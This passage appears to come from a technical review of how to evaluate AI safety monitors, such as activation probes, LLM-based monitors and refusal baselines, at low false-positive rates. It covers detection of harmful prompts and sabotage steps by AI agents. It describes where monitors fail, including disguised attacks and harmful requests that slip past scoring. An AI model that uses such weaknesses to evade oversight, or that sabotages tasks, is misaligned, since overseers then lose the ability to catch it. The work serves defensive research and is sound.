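The study also found that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. Training one refusal-predicting probe to do well at FPRs up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% budget, however, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, obtained after inspecting the test data. Training for the 5% budget instead lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Still, a developer who chose between hardened probes by AUROC could have discarded the better one for a 10% budget.

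### Does the monitor catch more than the model refuses?

A monitor adds little protection if it catches only requests that the language model would have refused anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) therefore treats each model's refusals as alarms, counting refusals of harmful prompts as detections and refusals of harmless ones as false positives.

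They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The prompts were hard because their wording suggested the opposite of their true label. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The median rate was 4.5%, and these are the median detection rates:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
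|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | 23% |
| Linear probe | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Nonlinear text classifier | 34.9% |
| Nonlinear probe | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, an earlier activation monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of known harmful and harmless prompts. It caught clearly fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and clearly more in none of them.

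Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes did better than Latent Guard. Mishra and colleagues trained these probes on 2,000 examples of each class, while the published Latent Guard uses 100. The extra data explain little of the difference, because Latent Guard still caught only 24% with the larger training set. The linear probe roughly matched the models' refusals. The nonlinear probe had a higher median, but it clearly beat the refusals in only two models and clearly did worse in two others. A nonlinear classifier trained on only the text of the same prompts did about as well as the nonlinear probe.

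Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts similar to the training data, so that test would not have shown any of these differences.

Latent Guard caught 44% when Mishra and colleagues took the activations from the last position before the reply instead of from the end of the user's request. But scores at that position closely followed the model's decision to refuse, so a harmful request that persuades the model to answer will tend to get a low score.

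The size of that gain is also uncertain because the study identified refusals by looking for fixed phrases. An audit of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used other phrases, so some of the monitor's extra detections were requests the model had already handled safely.

#### The benign prompts used for matching

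Matching two detectors at the same FPR settles the comparison only for the benign traffic used to match them. Mishra and colleagues repeated theirs with different harmless prompts. For the linear probe on the user's request, the median differences from the model's refusals were:

| Harmless prompts used to match the FPR | Difference in harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| All 536 | −2 points |
| 300 with attack-like wrapping | −8 points |
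| 236 with alarming words | +47 points |

The probe's training data included harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the probe gave the third group low scores. This allowed a much lower threshold, at which the probe caught many more harmful prompts but also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with attack-like wrapping, of which the models refused only 4%. Someone who reported only the results using benign prompts matched on alarming words could claim a huge improvement that would disappear on those with attack-like wrapping.

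### Sabotage probes that beat a language model at 1%

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour of probes at a low false-positive rate. They trained probes on FIBS, a new dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something that contradicts what it has been told. They then used the probes to look for sabotage by AI agents, a task outside the training data.

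After each step of an agent's work, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. This needs some extra computation by the monitored model, but much less than having a large language model review the whole transcript.

Kimi K3, a large language model, served as a comparison monitor. It was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught more sabotage steps than Kimi K3 on all three of the largest agents, in both SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The gap was widest on the largest Qwen3.5 model, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

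The AUROCs on SHADE-Arena were much closer, at 0.987 for the best probe and 0.977 for the best text monitor. Under the equal-variance formula, those values would give TPRs of 79% and 69% at a 1% FPR. The probes' actual advantage on the Qwen agent was more than twice that 10-point gap, so AUROC understated their value to an operator limited to a 1% FPR.

One text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat every probe at catching sabotage by Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena when Hollinsworth and colleagues counted its refusals to review a step as alarms. On the other two large agents, it gave the maximum score to more than 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold could meet the false-positive budget and it caught nothing. A text monitor with finer scores might have done better, so some of the probes' advantage may come from how the language models scored steps.

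Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the comparison. This makes the comparison fair by giving each detector the same false-positive rate, but it does not show that the rate would stay at 1% on new traffic. The results show that probes can perform very well at a 1% false-positive rate, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts, because the agents were not trained to evade the probes.

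### Comparing a hardened monitor with the original

To test whether hardening improved a monitor, a developer should choose a new threshold for each version so that both flag the same share of the same benign traffic. Keeping the old threshold gives the hardened monitor credit for detections that the original could have made by raising more false alarms.

In the earlier example of plain and disguised attacks, suppose hardening raises the mean benign score by 1.0, the disguised mean by 1.1 and the plain mean by 0.7. The results depend on the thresholds:

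| Monitor | Threshold | FPR | Disguised attacks caught | Plain attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| Hardened | 2.33 | 9.2% | 61% | 99% |
| Original | 1.33 | 9.2% | 57% | 99.6% |
| Hardened | 3.33 | 1% | 23% | 92% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, hardening raises detection of disguised attacks by only 3 percentage points and lowers detection of plain ones by almost 4. Hardening appears to triple detection of disguised attacks at the old threshold, but the original monitor catches nearly as many when it is allowed to flag 9.2% of benign traffic.

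Even the 3-point gain could be due to chance. If the developer tests each monitor on a separate sample of 200 disguised attacks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +11 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,500 attacks per monitor. Testing both monitors on the same attacks usually takes fewer attacks, because some of the random variation affects both results equally.

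The benign sample also adds uncertainty, because ten alarms on 1,000 benign items are compatible with a true FPR between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Over that range, the original monitor's detection of disguised attacks rises from 14% to 28%. Two monitors that each appear to have a 1% FPR could therefore differ in detection only because their true FPRs differ.

The developer can include this uncertainty by resampling the benign items and the attacks many times, resetting the thresholds each time, and calculating the difference in TPR. Mishra and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each comparison. Resampling whole conversations or users rather than individual messages keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when messages from the same source have similar scores.

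The developer should also repeat the training, since a good result from a single run may be luck. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference prompts for MTK on Mistral, detection of SAA at the 5% budget ranged from 0% to 100%, although the average AUROC over all families changed little. On every model, the standard settings they tested ranked first or second in average AUROC among about 50 runs.

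Evaluations should report results for each attack family, including the plain attacks that the original monitor already caught, because a hardened monitor can catch more of one family but miss more of others. Testing on families left out of training shows whether the improvement extends beyond known attacks. To support a claim about adaptive attackers, testers need to search for new attacks against each version separately, because old attacks against the original monitor favour the hardened one if its developers trained on them.

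Matching the monitors' FPRs on the test traffic shows only which monitor is better at a given FPR. A hardened monitor could be the better one and still exceed its FPR budget on fresh traffic, so the developer has to check its FPR there separately.

### What a robustness claim has to state

A reader can judge a claim that a monitor is robust only if it states:

- **The false-positive rate.** This means both the budget and the realised FPR, with an interval, and whether the rate applies to each token, step, exchange or conversation. In a cascade, the escalation rate and the final refusal rate are separate figures.
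- **The benign traffic.** The source and number of items matter for both setting the threshold and testing it. Hard negatives need their own FPR.
- **Detection by attack family.** Each TPR needs the number of attacks, an interval, and a note of whether the family appeared in the training data.
- **The attackers.** They may have used published prompts or adapted to the monitor. If they adapted, the claim should give their access to its scores and their number of attempts, as Anthropic's red-team figures partly do with a count of test queries.
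- **The comparison.** The original monitor should have the same realised FPR on the same traffic. The model's own refusals and a classifier that uses only text are useful additional baselines.
- **The system tested.** The results belong to a particular probe, threshold and version of the language model, and the claim should give the variation between training runs.
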